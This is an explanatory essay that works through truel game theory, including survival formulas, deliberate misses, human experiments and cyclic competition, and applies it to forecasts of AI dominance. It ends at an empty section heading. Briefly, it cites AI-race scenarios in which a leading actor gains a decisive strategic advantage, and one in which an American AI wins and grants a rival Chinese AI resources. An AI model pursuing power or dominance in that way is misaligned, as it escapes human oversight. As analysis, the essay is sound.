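# Why the strongest agent need not win a conflict with three or more sides, and what this means for AI forecasts

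## The claim and the conditions it needs

The stronger party is the favourite in a fight between two, but the strongest may not be in a fight among three or more, because the others can attack it first. Under some rules, the strongest party is the least likely to survive and the weakest is the most likely. Game theorists study this effect with the truel, a duel with three participants in which each chooses whom to shoot at. Amengual and Toral, in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, trace the game to a 1946 puzzle book. The economist Martin Shubik discussed it in a 1954 essay on whether the fittest necessarily survives, and coined the name in the 1960s. Political scientists have since applied it to elections with several candidates, and biologists have used it to study why weaker types persist in nature.

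This matters for AI forecasts because in many of them the most capable actor decides the outcome. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else. *2028* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, argues for a milder claim, that the political system that builds the most advanced AI will shape the rules for it. If rivals can gang up on a leader, a forecast needs a separate argument for why the leader would still decide the outcome.

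### Two players

Player A hits with probability a and player B with probability b. This probability, called marksmanship, is the only kind of strength in the game. Before each shot, the shooter is chosen at random, with equal odds for each player still standing. The first hit ends the duel.

Archetti (2011), in *Survival of the weakest in N-person duels and the maintenance of variation*, derives A's chance of winning, P, from what can happen on a single turn. A gets the shot and hits with probability a/2, and has won. B gets the shot and hits with probability b/2, and A has lost. Otherwise somebody has missed, both players stand where they stood before, and A's chance is P again. So

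P = a/2 + (1 − a/2 − b/2) × P

which gives P = a/(a + b). By the same reasoning B wins with probability b/(a + b).

A player who hits 80% of the time therefore beats one who hits 40% of the time in two duels out of three. The odds depend only on the ratio of the two hit rates. If both rates were a tenth as high, the duel would last longer, but the odds would still be two to one. A forecaster can identify the favourite in any duel of this kind from a ranking by marksmanship, and can calculate the odds from the ratio.

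Turn order can make the weaker player the favourite even when there are only two players. If the weaker player, B, always shoots first and the two then alternate, Amengual and Toral find that B is the favourite whenever b exceeds a/(1 + a), which is about 0.44 for a = 0.8. But this advantage is a handicap set by the rules. It doesn't depend on either player's decisions, because a player with only one opponent has nothing to decide.

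Adding a third player does not by itself upset the ranking either. Amengual and Toral point out that if all three shoot at random targets, their chances of winning stay proportional to their marksmanship. Players who hit with probability 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 would win about 44%, 33% and 22% of the time. The result changes when players choose their targets. Rational players pick the target that serves them best given what the others are doing, and a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. When the shooter is picked at random, the truel has exactly one equilibrium, in which every player attacks the most dangerous of its remaining rivals. This is called the strongest-opponent strategy. While all three remain, it makes both weaker players aim at the best shot, and nobody aims at the worst.

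### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The most modest claim is that the strongest agent may lose, which is true even in a duel. A shooter with 80% accuracy loses a third of its duels against one with 40% accuracy. In the three-way fight with random targets, it loses more often than it wins but is still more likely to win than either opponent. A forecaster would therefore be right to rank it first in both cases.

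A much bolder claim is that the strongest agent may not be the most likely to survive, in which case ranking the agents by strength gives the wrong favourite. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* describes a version of the three-person duel in which the players shoot in a fixed rotation and the weakest does best by firing into the ground until one of the others is out. With hit probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the players' chances of winning are 33%, 19% and 48% respectively, so the weakest is the most likely to win and the middle player the least.

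The boldest claim is that survival may run in exactly the reverse order of strength. This happens with the same three players when each shooter is picked at random: their chances of surviving, from strongest to weakest, are 30%, 33% and 37%. The gap between the strongest and the weakest is only about half as wide as in the fixed rotation. Both cases count as a reversal, meaning that a stronger party has a lower chance of surviving than a weaker one.

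The three claims need different evidence. One war in which a weak state outlived a strong one supports the first but is almost no evidence for the other two, because even the likeliest survivor sometimes loses. Showing that the strongest was not the likeliest survivor takes many comparable cases, or a model whose assumptions fit the case. All three claims are only about what may happen, and the strongest can still be the favourite. When Amengual and Toral set the best player's marksmanship at 1 and varied the other two players', the best player was the favourite over a larger range of combinations than either rival.

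### What counts as surviving

In a truel, the shooting continues until one player is left, so surviving, finishing first and being the sole survivor are the same event. Ferguson counts the last player standing as the winner and the other two as losers, so coming second is worth no more than third.

Outside the game, surviving, finishing first and being the sole survivor are different outcomes. A party survives if it still exists and can still act when the conflict ends. It finishes first if it ranks highest at that point, even if rivals remain. It is the sole survivor only if its rivals are gone. A company can survive for decades in third place, and a state can come out of a war as the leading power while all its enemies still exist. The value of finishing first also varies. The economist Jason Furman, interviewed by Sweet (2026) in *Who'll win AI race?*, expects being first in AI to matter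 only in some areas.

The distinction also affects how the parties behave. In *Quantum two and three person duels*, which builds on the classical game, each player prefers surviving to not surviving, and prefers to survive with as few others as possible. If being the sole survivor is worth 1, surviving as one of two is worth u₂ and surviving as one of three is worth u₃, with 0 < u₃ ≤ u₂ ≤ 1. When u₃ is close to 0, the result is the usual fight to the finish. When u₃ is 1, the players have no reason to shoot, because surviving together is worth as much to them as surviving alone. The modeller therefore has to assume how much the parties want their rivals gone, and for most real contests nobody has a good estimate of this.

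A world is multipolar if several powers survive and none can dominate the rest, and the opposite is a unipolar world. Some outcomes fall between the two. In one ending of AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, the leading American AI finishes first, but a weaker Chinese AI also survives. The American AI grants it some resources in deep space in return for its cooperation.

### The five conditions

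To get from "the others can choose their target" to "the strongest is in trouble", the argument needs all of the following:

1. At least three parties can harm one another.
2. Each party can choose its target.
3. The parties can see who is stronger than whom.
4. The strongest party's rivals gain by removing it first.
5. No party can beat all the others together.

None of these conditions is guaranteed to hold, so later sections examine whether they hold in variants of the game, in the history of states, in experiments with AI agents, and in the AI industry.

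Counting the sides takes judgment. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, describes the AI race as a contest between the United States and China in which private labs increasingly rival states in power and reach. The race is a duel, where ranking the sides by strength works, if only the two governments count as players, but it has many sides if the labs count too. Forecasters have changed their own assumptions about this. In AI 2027, a single company dominates the American side, while the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives that company two domestic competitors only a month behind.

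Ordinary commerce fits the truel worst on choice of target. A developer that releases a better and cheaper model takes customers from all its competitors at once, whether it wants to or not. Archetti models this indirect competition by letting each shot also do some of its damage to the player who was not the target. When target and bystander suffer equally, the formulas reduce to a/(a + b + c) for the strongest player and likewise for the others, so the players again rank in order of strength, as they do with random shooting. Lawsuits, cyberattacks and export bans are different because someone has to choose their targets.

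The classical game assumes a lot about what players can see. Archetti treats their skills as common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them and knows that the others know them too. The closest equivalent in AI is a capability ranking, which orders AI systems or developers by measured ability, as a benchmark index does. Public rankings omit capabilities that labs haven't disclosed, and *AI 2027* puts the public months behind the labs' internal capabilities. In any case, rivals act on what they believe. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that if other states perceive American AI as a severe enough threat, the risk of preventive action against the United States may rise even if the feared capability is technically impossible. A party can therefore become a target merely by looking strongest, and may avoid becoming one by hiding its strength.

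In the truel, the two-player formula implies that the weaker players gain by removing the strongest first. With the players at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 again, the middle player wins 60% of the time if it removes the strongest and faces the weakest, but 43% if it removes the weakest and faces the strongest. The weakest player wins 40% of the time against the middle player and 33% against the strongest. Each would rather face the other in the final duel, so both aim at the strongest.

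The weaker players need no agreement to target the strongest. Amengual and Toral's rules forbid coalitions, in which parties agree to act together, so a leader cannot protect itself just by keeping its rivals from talking to each other. However, the calculation assumes that the strongest player is no harder to hit than the weakest, and real leaders are often better defended. It also assumes three players. With four, and no extreme differences in skill, Archetti finds that only the weakest should aim at the strongest, while each of the others does best to shoot at the player just below it in skill.

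Finally, the rules of the truel largely prevent any player from beating all the others together. Even a player who never misses removes only one rival per shot, and the others may get their turn first. A party that could disarm all its rivals at once would have little to fear from being their favourite target. Writers on AI call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, a level of advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". Patell and Guest use a newer definition that adds permanence, under which the holder can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power indefinitely.

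Being ahead falls far short of that. Proponents of the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues report them, think a leader could get there quickly, because AI that does AI research would turn even a small lead into one that nobody can catch. Patell and Guest answer that it is "not at all clear" such an advantage is possible, since its holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below disastrous levels. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning the race would bring complete domination over the losers. Even if the proponents are right, the leader must first pass through a period in which its rivals can see what is coming and can still act together to stop it. Their reasons for attacking first are strongest then. AI 2027 predicts that the trailing countries will push for an international agreement at that stage, and that they may go to war if they do not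 get one.

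## The three-way duel, worked through

In the 1946 version of the truel, from Kinnaird's *Encyclopedia of Puzzles and Pastimes*, three contestants take turns shooting at each other's balloons in a fixed order, and anyone whose balloon bursts is out. Ferguson credits L. Moser with a 1948 solution, published in the *American Mathematical Monthly*, in which the least accurate contestant fires into the ground. Shubik's 1954 essay replaced the fixed order with a random one, so nobody knows who will shoot next.

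The game theorist D. Marc Kilgour developed much of the theory that followed. In *The simultaneous truel* (1971), he let all the survivors fire at once and found that many cases have a single equilibrium, in which the poorest marksman is the most likely to survive. He turned to players who shoot one after another in papers of 1975 and 1977, and in 1997 he and Steven Brams reviewed the subject in *Mathematics Magazine*. *Truel in the Sun* (2020), a short account of that review, quotes their warning that the best way to play can depend on slight changes in the rules. It also quotes the findings they considered robust, beginning with "the weakness of being the best marksman".

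*Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff* (2024) proves that an equilibrium exists for any number of players, but leaves for future work the case in which a player may choose not to shoot.

### The random-order truel

The players are A, B and C, with marksmanship a, b and c, where a is the highest and c the lowest. Each shooter is chosen at random, as in Shubik's version, and everyone follows the strongest-opponent strategy, so A aims at B, while B and C aim at A. The game begins with a three-way stage that lasts until one player is hit, followed by a duel between the two who remain.

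A miss in the first stage changes nothing, so the outcome of the stage depends only on who scores the first hit. On any given turn, A hits B with probability a/3, B hits A with probability b/3, and C hits A with probability c/3. The first hit therefore eliminates B with probability a/(a + b + c) and A with probability (b + c)/(a + b + c). C cannot be eliminated at this stage because nobody is aiming at it.

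In the duel, each player's chance of winning is its share of the two players' combined marksmanship, as in any random-order duel. Multiplying the two stages together gives

P(A) = a/(a + b + c) × a/(a + c) = a²/((a + b + c)(a + c))

P(B) = (b + c)/(a + b + c) × b/(b + c) = b/(a + b + c)

P(C) = 1 − P(A) − P(B) = c(2a + c)/((a + b + c)(a + c))

Toral and Amengual, in *Distribution of winners in truel games*, reach the same formulas by treating the game as a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the current state (here, on who is still standing). Their example has a perfect shot, an 80% shot and a 50% shot:

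| Player | Marksmanship | Reaches the final duel | Wins the duel once there | Survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 43.5% | 66.7% | 29.0% |
| B | 0.8 | 56.5% | 61.5% | 34.8% |
| C | 0.5 | 100% | 36.2% | 36.2% |

Among players who reach the final duel, the stronger ones are more likely to win it. C beats A only one time in three and B about 38% of the time. The reversal comes entirely from the first stage, which C always survives and A usually doesn't.

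If all three picked their targets at random, A would survive 43.5% of the time, B 34.8% and C 21.7%. When the players choose their targets instead, A's chance falls by 14.5 points and C's rises by the same amount. B's chance is the same in both cases for any a, b and c, because the help C gives B in eliminating A is cancelled out by B then having to beat C.

### Why everyone aims at the strongest rival

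So far we have assumed who aims at whom. Each player would rather face the less accurate opponent in the final duel, which is a reason to aim at the more accurate one. *Truel in the Sun* points out that this choice matters only if the shot hits, since a miss has the same effect whoever the target was.

This reasoning holds whatever the other two players do. In the random-order game, the strongest-opponent strategy is therefore a dominant strategy, which is a stronger result than an equilibrium because the strategy is best against every combination of choices the others could make. A player who follows it needs to know which rival shoots better, but doesn't have to predict what the others will do or assume they are rational.

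Amengual and Toral show how players would arrive at these targets from a very different starting point. At first the two best shots both aim at C, and C aims at B. The players then reconsider one at a time:

| A aims at | B aims at | C aims at | A survives | B survives | C survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | B | 58% | 35% | 7% |
| C | C | A | 43% | 48% | 8% |
| C | A | A | 24% | 54% | 22% |
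| B | A | A | 29% | 35% | 36% |

C switches targets first, from B to A, and gains about one percentage point. B then switches to A and goes from 48% to 54%. A, now down to 24% and still aiming at C, switches to B and recovers to 29%. After that, no player can do better by changing only its own target. Amengual and Toral note that the players settle on the same targets whatever targets they start with and whatever order they reconsider in.

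C's chance rises from 7% to 36% over these changes, but C's own decision adds only one percentage point. The rest comes from B's decision to stop shooting at C, and then from A's decision to do the same. C's decision affects the other two much more, lowering A's chance by more than 14 points and raising B's by nearly as much.

If the two best shots, A and B, agreed to eliminate C first, A would survive 43% of the time instead of 29%, and B 48% instead of 35% (the second row of the table versus the last). But each would do even better by breaking the agreement while the other kept it. B would survive 54% of the time by turning on A, and A 48% by turning on B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if neither defects than if both do. Kilgour and Brams also list "the fragility of pacts" among their robust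 findings.

### The cost of overtaking

The formulas also show that a player can reduce its chance of survival by becoming the strongest. Suppose player X has rivals with marksmanship 0.8 and 0.5. With marksmanship 0.79, X is the middle player and survives with probability 0.79/2.09, or about 38%. If X practises until it reaches 0.81, it becomes the strongest of the three, and its chance falls by 14 percentage points to 0.81²/(2.11 × 1.31), or about 24%. The rival at 0.8 gains about as much, although its marksmanship hasn't changed.

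Further practice doesn't make up the loss:

| X's marksmanship | Who aims at X while three remain | X survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | nobody | 44% |
| 0.51 | the rival at 0.8 | 28% |
| 0.79 | the rival at 0.8 | 38% |
| 0.81 | both rivals | 24% |
| 1.00 | both rivals | 29% |

Greater accuracy helps X as long as its rank stays the same. Each time X overtakes a rival, though, one more rival starts aiming at it. Against these two rivals, X does worse with perfect accuracy than with an accuracy of 0.79, and it does best with an accuracy just under 0.5.

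When X's accuracy rises from 0.79 to 0.81, only the weakest player changes its target, switching from the rival at 0.8 to X. X and the rival aim at each other throughout, because each is the better shot of the other's two opponents. X's entire loss therefore comes from the weakest player's switch, which improves that player's own chance of survival by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the weakest player kept aiming at the rival, X would survive about 38% of the time even as the strongest.

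This makes the sudden drop less certain than it looks in the arithmetic. The drop depends on the weakest player being able to tell 0.81 from 0.80 and having no other reason to prefer one target. A grudge against one of the two, or a slightly clearer line of fire, would easily outweigh a tenth of a point. When several players are close together at the top, the model is good at showing how much being the target hurts a player's chances, but poor at predicting which of them it will be.

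If players could choose their own accuracy, they would take this disadvantage into account. Ferguson has three players pick their accuracies in turn, each seeing the earlier choices, before they play Shubik's random-order game. The first picks 0.5, the second picks 1, and the third picks a value just below 0.5. Their chances of winning are about 25%, 33% and 42%, so the player with the middle accuracy is worst off here, rather than the perfect shot. The third player could have chosen perfect or near-perfect aim, but it does better by staying just below the less accurate of its two rivals. If the first player picked anything above 0.5, the second would go just below it and the third just below that, leaving the first with little more than one chance in six.

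Poor aim is not a good policy in general. X's rivals were fixed and known, and one of them was nearly as accurate as X. Toral and Amengual also consider a large competition in which each game draws three players at random from a population where every level of marksmanship from 0 to 1 is equally common. Under random-order rules, players with marksmanship 1 win most often, even though both rivals target them in nearly every game. The rivals are usually so much less accurate that their combined fire doesn't make up the difference. For instance, when the perfect marksman faces rivals at 2/3 and 1/3, the formulas give it a 37.5% chance of surviving, the middle player 33.3% and the weakest 29.2%.

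### Missing on purpose

The same three players finish in the opposite order if they shoot in a fixed rotation with the weakest first. *Quantum two and three person duels* introduces the classical game with this case. C hits with probability 1/3, B hits with probability 2/3, and A never misses. C shoots first, then B, then A, repeating in that order. Any player may fire into the air.

The final duels come first in the calculation, because everything else depends on them. If C has the first shot in a duel with B, it wins immediately with probability 1/3. Otherwise B shoots, and with probability 1/3 B misses too, which puts C back where it started. C's chance, P, therefore satisfies

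P = 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) × P

which gives P = 3/7. Against A, C gets a single shot, because A will not miss in reply. Its chance there is 1/3.

While all three are standing, A aims at B. A's shot is certain to remove one opponent, and the other then gets a shot at A, so A would rather leave C, which misses more often. B has to aim at A, because if B shoots at C, A's next shot removes B whether or not B hit.

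Now suppose that C fires its first shot into the air. With probability 2/3, B hits A, and C has the first shot in a duel with B. With probability 1/3, B misses, A removes B, and C has its one shot at A. C survives with probability

2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63

or 39.7%. B survives if it hits A and then wins the duel, which has probability 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63, or 38.1%. A survives only if B misses it and then C does, with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63, or 22.2%.

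C has two alternatives, and both are worse. If C shoots at A and hits, it faces B, but now B has the first shot. C needs B to miss and then has its usual 3/7, so its chance is 1/3 × 3/7 = 1/7. If C shoots at A and misses, it is in the same position as if it had fired into the air. Aiming at A therefore gives C

1/3 × 1/7 + 2/3 × 25/63 = 59/189

or 31.2%. If C shoots at B and hits, A removes C with the next shot, so C's only hope is to miss. That comes to 2/3 × 25/63 = 50/189, or 26.5%. Dorraki, Allison and Abbott (2019), in *Truels and strategies for survival*, considered a player who turns the gun on itself, and found that when the strongest player never misses, this is exactly as good for the weakest as aiming at the middle player. In both cases a hit is fatal to C and a miss does no harm.

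Hitting A removes the most dangerous player, which was reason enough for C to shoot in the random-order game. But when the players shoot in rotation, a hit by C gives B the first shot in the remaining duel. If C waits until A or B removes the other, C always shoots first. For a poor marksman, shooting first in the duel matters more than the chance to choose an opponent.

In the random-order game, a hit by C does not guarantee the surviving opponent the next shot, because the next shooter is chosen at random. If A, B and C hit with probabilities 1, 0.8 and 0.5, C survives 36.2% of the time by joining B in shooting at A, and 35.6% of the time by firing into the air until one of the others falls.

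Even in the rotation, C should not always miss on purpose. Toral and Amengual give the exact condition, which simplifies when A is a perfect shot and the order is C, B, A. C should then shoot at A if (1 − b)² × (1 − c) is greater than b, and miss on purpose if it is smaller. Shooting at A is better only if B hits less than about 38% of the time, however bad C's own aim is. When B is that poor a shot, C can't rely on it to deal with A, and B is not much of a threat in a duel even with the first shot. With marksmanship 1, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, C survives 15.5% of the time if it shoots at A and 15.1% if it misses on purpose. Missing on purpose lowers C's chances very little in such a case, and raises them a lot in others. Dorraki and colleagues simulated a million games for each combination of the two weaker players' marksmanship, with the strongest at 1. The range of combinations in which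 the weakest is the favourite was much larger when it missed on purpose than when it shot at the strongest. If it picks at random between its two opponents, as it might if it didn't know which was the better shot, that range shrinks to a narrow strip.

Most of what C gains by standing aside comes out of B's chance of winning. *Triple Duel* analyses a version of the puzzle in which A, B and C hit with probability 1, 0.8 and 0.5 and draw lots for their places in the rotation. C again does best to wait, which leaves A and B to fight each other, with equal chances of shooting first. C then wins with probability 47/90, or 52%, compared with 36% in the random-order game. A's chance hardly changes, at 30% instead of 29%. B's falls from 35% to 18%, because B now has to fight A without C's help, and if B wins that fight, C gets the first shot at B.

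If all three duelists are perfect shots and the number of rounds is unlimited, anyone who removes a rival becomes the remaining rival's next target. As *Quantum two and three person duels* points out, nobody then wants to be the first to hit anyone, and all three survive.

If the fight continues until one player is left, C's advantage is that A and B shoot at each other while all three are alive. C must still win the duel that follows, and in both worked examples it is the underdog there, even when the rotation gives it the first shot. It therefore has to shoot well enough to have a reasonable chance of winning the duel. If C's marksmanship in the random-order example were 0.05 instead of 0.5, nobody would aim at it in the first stage and it would always reach the duel, but it would survive only about 5% of the time, and A would be the most likely survivor at 51%.

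## When the reversal appears and when it disappears

In the random-order truel, the strongest player is the favourite slightly more often than not. The survival formulas depend only on the ratios between the players' marksmanship, so setting a = 1 covers every case. A is then more likely to survive than B if

1/((1 + b + c)(1 + c)) > b/(1 + b + c), which means b < 1/(1 + c)

and more likely to survive than C if

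1 > c(2 + c), which means c < √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

A is therefore the favourite only if the weakest player is less than about 41% as accurate as A and the middle player is not too close behind A. For example, b can be as high as 0.91 if c is 0.1, but must be below 0.71 if c is 0.4.

Suppose that every pair of values with c < b < 1 is equally likely. The pairs that meet both conditions cover an area of ln √2 − (√2 − 1)²/2, or 0.261, out of a total of 0.5, so A is the favourite in 52% of cases. The same method gives 19% for B and 28% for C. In 22.5% of cases, the weakest agent is the most likely to survive and the strongest is the least likely.

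These percentages depend on the assumption that skills are evenly spread. The strongest player, A, does worst when all three are almost equally good. A's chance of surviving is then close to 1/6, B's to 1/3 and C's to 1/2. The order of shooting matters too. When the players shoot in a fixed rotation with the weakest first, A is the most likely to survive in less than a quarter of cases and C in about two-fifths.

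The strongest player does better over a long series of games against varied opponents. In Toral and Amengual's competition between random trios, perfect shots have the best record when the firing order is random. They win about 42% of their games, though they would win 52% if everyone picked targets at random. But when players fire in a fixed rotation, Amengual and Toral find that those who hit about 55% of their shots have the best record, even though they are the best shot of the three in only 30% of their games.

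### More than three players

Amengual and Toral also simulated larger fights in which everyone aims at the strongest remaining rival. With four players, those with marksmanship of about 0.45 win most often, and this winning level falls towards zero as the number of players rises to 50. The most accurate players tend to be eliminated first. The runners-up are mostly very poor shots who reach the final duel because nobody has aimed at them, and then lose it.

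However, aiming at the strongest rival is not always the best strategy with four players. As Archetti found, the second- and third-best shots normally do better to aim at the player just below them. Take four players who hit with probability 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and shoot in random order:

| Marksmanship | Survives if everyone aims at the strongest rival | Survives if everyone picks its best target |
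|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13% | 28% |
| 0.8 | 19% | 22% |
| 0.6 | 32% | 24% |
| 0.4 | 36% | 26% |

The 0.8 player has a reason to leave the strongest alone. If it removes the strongest, it becomes the best shot of the remaining three and has a 30% chance of surviving. If it removes the 0.6 player, its chance is 36%, because the strongest is still there to draw fire. The 0.6 player does best by removing the 0.4 player, which makes it the weakest of the remaining three and gives it a 41% chance. Only the 0.4 player does best by removing the strongest.

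When everyone reasons this way, the strongest player becomes the most likely survivor instead of the least likely. Amengual and Toral's result for large groups therefore holds when players simply attack the leader out of habit, but it may not hold when they consider what position they will be in afterwards.

### Firing at once, and stopping early

Simultaneous fire can greatly improve the weakest player's chances. With marksmanship of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the random-order formulas give the players survival chances of 47%, 40% and 13%. If all three fire at once and still aim at their strongest opponent, the chances become 27%, 12% and 57%, and nobody survives in the remaining 4% of fights. When A or B hits an opponent in the random-order game, that opponent cannot shoot back. When everyone fires together, A and B often eliminate each other in the same volley, and C wins without hitting anyone.

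The weakest can lose this advantage by becoming a better shot. If C's marksmanship is 0.4 instead of 0.1, B does slightly better by aiming at C, because C has a fair chance of hitting A by itself, and B wins if A and C fall in the same volley. In the resulting equilibrium, A aims at B, B at C and C at A. A survives 44% of the time, C 16% and B 8%, and about a third of the fights leave nobody alive. If B aimed at A instead, A's chance would be 11% and C's 69%, while B's would change by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Kilgour's finding that the poorest marksman does best in many simultaneous truels therefore doesn't extend to all of them.

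A limit on the number of rounds, or on ammunition, changes whom the players target near the end of the fight. Suppose that C hits 1/3 of the time, B hits 2/3 of the time and A never misses, that they shoot in that order, and that the game stops after one round. Surviving as one of two is worth half as much as surviving alone. A shoots last, so it gains equally from removing either rival. If it chooses between them at random, C still does best to fire into the air. B then shoots at A and hits two times in three. When B misses, A removes either B or C. Two players always survive. B and C each survive with probability 5/6, and A with probability 1/3.

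*Quantum two and three person duels* notes that with a fixed number of rounds, the weakest player may at some stage do better by helping the middle player against the strongest, particularly if the middle player is a poor shot. In the one-round example, C should fire at A if B hits less than a third of the time, because C can't count on B to remove A, and A may aim its last shot at C.

### Players who do not need to be the last one left

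A player who only wants to stay alive has no reason to shoot a rival who isn't a threat. *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (Kehagias, 2023) studies two players who may both fire on every turn. Each earns one unit for every turn it stays alive and nothing for killing the other, and later turns count for less. If each player must use the same rule on every turn, the game has exactly two equilibria, one in which both players always shoot and one in which neither ever does.

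Both players do much better if neither shoots. Suppose each player hits half the time, and each turn is worth 90% as much as the one before. On a scale where surviving forever is worth 1, constant shooting is worth 0.42 to each of them. If one player hits 80% of the time and the other 40%, constant shooting is worth 0.60 to the stronger and 0.19 to the weaker, so even the stronger player does better if neither shoots.

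But each player may still shoot because it expects the other to. A player facing someone who never shoots also loses nothing by shooting, so the peace is easily broken. Kehagias shows that a threat can preserve the peace, because neither player can gain by shooting first if each holds its fire until the other shoots and then shoots for the rest of the game.

Players who do want to be the sole survivor may still cooperate for a time. Amengual and Toral write that in "cooperative truels", which Bossert, Brams and Kilgour studied in 2002, players improve their chances by agreeing on a common target. The target may be the weakest player, as when the two best shots make a pact.

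### Experiments with people

*Uelative Conflict* (Cole, 1970) reports the most detailed of the early experiments with human players. ("Uelative" is a coinage for conflicts that at most one party can win.) Eight groups of three male students played for 14 sessions of three hours each. In the basic game, each player started with 20 points and had to attack one rival per turn. All three chose their targets at the same time, and every attack hit. The players differed only in how many points their attacks removed. A sole survivor won 100 points, and the top scorer in each group over six hours of play received double pay.

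Each version of the basic game was played 624 times, with these results:

| Points removed per attack | Strongest is sole survivor | Middle | Weakest | Nobody survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 / 6 / 5 | 15% | 19% | 23% | 43% |
| 8 / 6 / 4 | 17% | 19% | 26% | 37% |
| 9 / 6 / 3 | 13% | 7% | 11% | 69% |
| 10 / 6 / 2 | 9% | 1% | 5% | 84% |
| 11 / 6 / 1 | 95% | 1% | 3% | 1% |

When the players were closely matched, the weakest survived most often and the strongest least often. The reversal disappeared at 9/6/3, where the strongest survived slightly more often than the weakest, although usually nobody won. The games came from only eight groups, so small differences between the percentages mean little. In earlier experiments of the same kind, Cole found that players preferred to attack the stronger rival, but did not find that the strongest was less likely to survive.

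The jump between the last two rows depends on whether the strongest player survives its fight with the weakest. In the 10/6/2 game, the strongest spends two turns eliminating the middle player and loses 16 points to its two attackers, which leaves it with 4. It needs two more turns to eliminate the weakest and loses exactly 4 points during them, so both are eliminated at the same time. In the 11/6/1 game, the strongest has 6 points left after the first two turns and loses only 2 more, so it survives.

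The weakest player did much worse than the theory predicts. If everyone had kept attacking the stronger rival in the 9/6/3 game, the two stronger players would have eliminated each other on the third turn and left the weakest untouched. Cole's own model, which allowed for some variation in the players' choices, predicted that the weakest would win about two-thirds of these games, but it won 11%. About nine in ten players attacked the stronger rival on the first turn, but on the second the strongest did so only 51% of the time and the middle player 60%. After a typical first turn, the weakest still had all 20 of its points and the others had 11 each. Because its rivals had left it alone, it now had the most points, which gave them a new reason to attack it. This can't happen in the usual truel, where a shot either eliminates its target or does no damage.

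Hartman (1970), in *Development and Test of a Model of Conflict in a Truel*, used a game in which every attack removed one point and stronger players started with more points. The two weaker players fairly consistently attacked the strongest, but the strongest player's target depended on how the points were distributed. Hartman points out that the strongest may have good reason to attack the weakest under these rules. Both rivals do the same damage per turn, and the one with fewer points is quicker to eliminate.

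In another version of the game, Cole let players pass instead of attacking, to test whether they would stop fighting. If all the survivors passed three times in a row, they shared the 100 points in proportion to what they had left. Players passed 17% of the time when all three were equally strong, 8% in the 9/6/3 game and about 1% in the 10/6/2 game. Cole suggests that they passed so rarely because they could hardly communicate and had to trust both rivals at once. The bonus for the top scorer gave them another reason to fight.

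In *An experimental simulation of an internation truel* (Willis and Long, 1967), each player represented a nation and could also choose not to attack. Cole reports that the players were equally strong, could destroy a rival with one attack and could retaliate. If all three held back for two moves in a row, they nearly always kept holding back until the game ended. Once anyone attacked, all three were nearly always eliminated. The prospect of retaliation made trust less necessary, because an attacker could expect to gain nothing.

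*Conflict and Survival in Triads* (Hartman, Phillips and Cole, 1976) concluded from a later laboratory game that more powerful players are less likely to survive, unless one player is at least as powerful as all its potential enemies combined. Cole's results suggest that a player needs more power than that to be safe. In the 10/6/2 game, the strongest player could do more damage per turn than both rivals together, yet it was the sole survivor only 9% of the time. The 1976 paper also found that aggressive players were more likely to survive than peaceful ones, so firing into the air is not an advantage in every three-way conflict.

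### Rules that favour the strongest

In the ordinary truel, both opponents shoot at the strongest player, and all it gains from a hit is one fewer enemy. It does better if it can add a defeated rival's strength to its own. In Amengual and Toral's version, the three players hold different opinions, and a successful shot converts its target instead of eliminating it. The game ends when everyone agrees. Each player still does best to aim at its most persuasive opponent, but with persuasiveness of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, the players' opinions win 39%, 38% and 23% of the time. In the ordinary game, the corresponding players survive 29%, 35% and 36% of the time.

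The strongest agent, A, is no more likely to score the first hit than before, but it gains more from one. Once A has eliminated B in the ordinary game, it wins the final duel with C 67% of the time. If A has converted B instead, both argue for A's opinion against C, and A's opinion wins 89% of the time. C also loses much of the benefit of being ignored, because in the final stage it may face two opponents who share an opinion.

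The strongest agent also gains from meeting its rivals one at a time. Amengual and Toral placed 2,500 players from three groups on a grid, where they fought their neighbours but never members of their own group. The groups had marksmanship of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and made up 30%, 30% and 40% of the players. In a typical run with random-order shooting, the strongest group won. Most three-way fights happened early. As the grid emptied, the survivors met more often in pairs, where the better shot has the advantage. When the weakest shot first, the weakest group won a typical run. Under either rule, the result depended on the groups' starting sizes.

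*Random multi-player games* (2021) calculates how many duels it takes to offset the disadvantage of being the best shot in a truel. Its population contains perfect shots and players who hit half the time, and whichever type survives more often becomes more common. If a fraction p of the encounters are duels and the rest are truels, the proportion of perfect shots settles at

(7p − 1)/(3(1 − p))

as long as p is between 1/7 and 2/5. If a quarter of the encounters are duels, for example, a third of the population are perfect shots. They die out if fewer than one encounter in seven is a duel, and take over completely if more than two in five are.

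## Cyclic competition, where no single ranking exists

In a truel, marksmanship ranks the players in a single order, so if A is the favourite in a duel with B, and B is the favourite in a duel with C, then A is also the favourite against C. Rock-paper-scissors has no such order, because rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock. In cyclic competition like this, each party beats one rival and loses to the other, so a forecaster can't say whether "the strongest" will survive without first defining strength in some other way.

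Biologists who study such cycles usually measure a species' strength by how fast it kills or displaces the one rival it can beat. In *Rock-scissors-paper and the survival of the weakest*, Frean and Abraham (2001) found that the weakest of three species by this measure should have the largest population. Where populations rise and fall, it should also be the least likely to die out. Frean and Abraham describe cycles as fairly rare among land plants but common among sea creatures that live attached to one spot.

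### How attacking less can help

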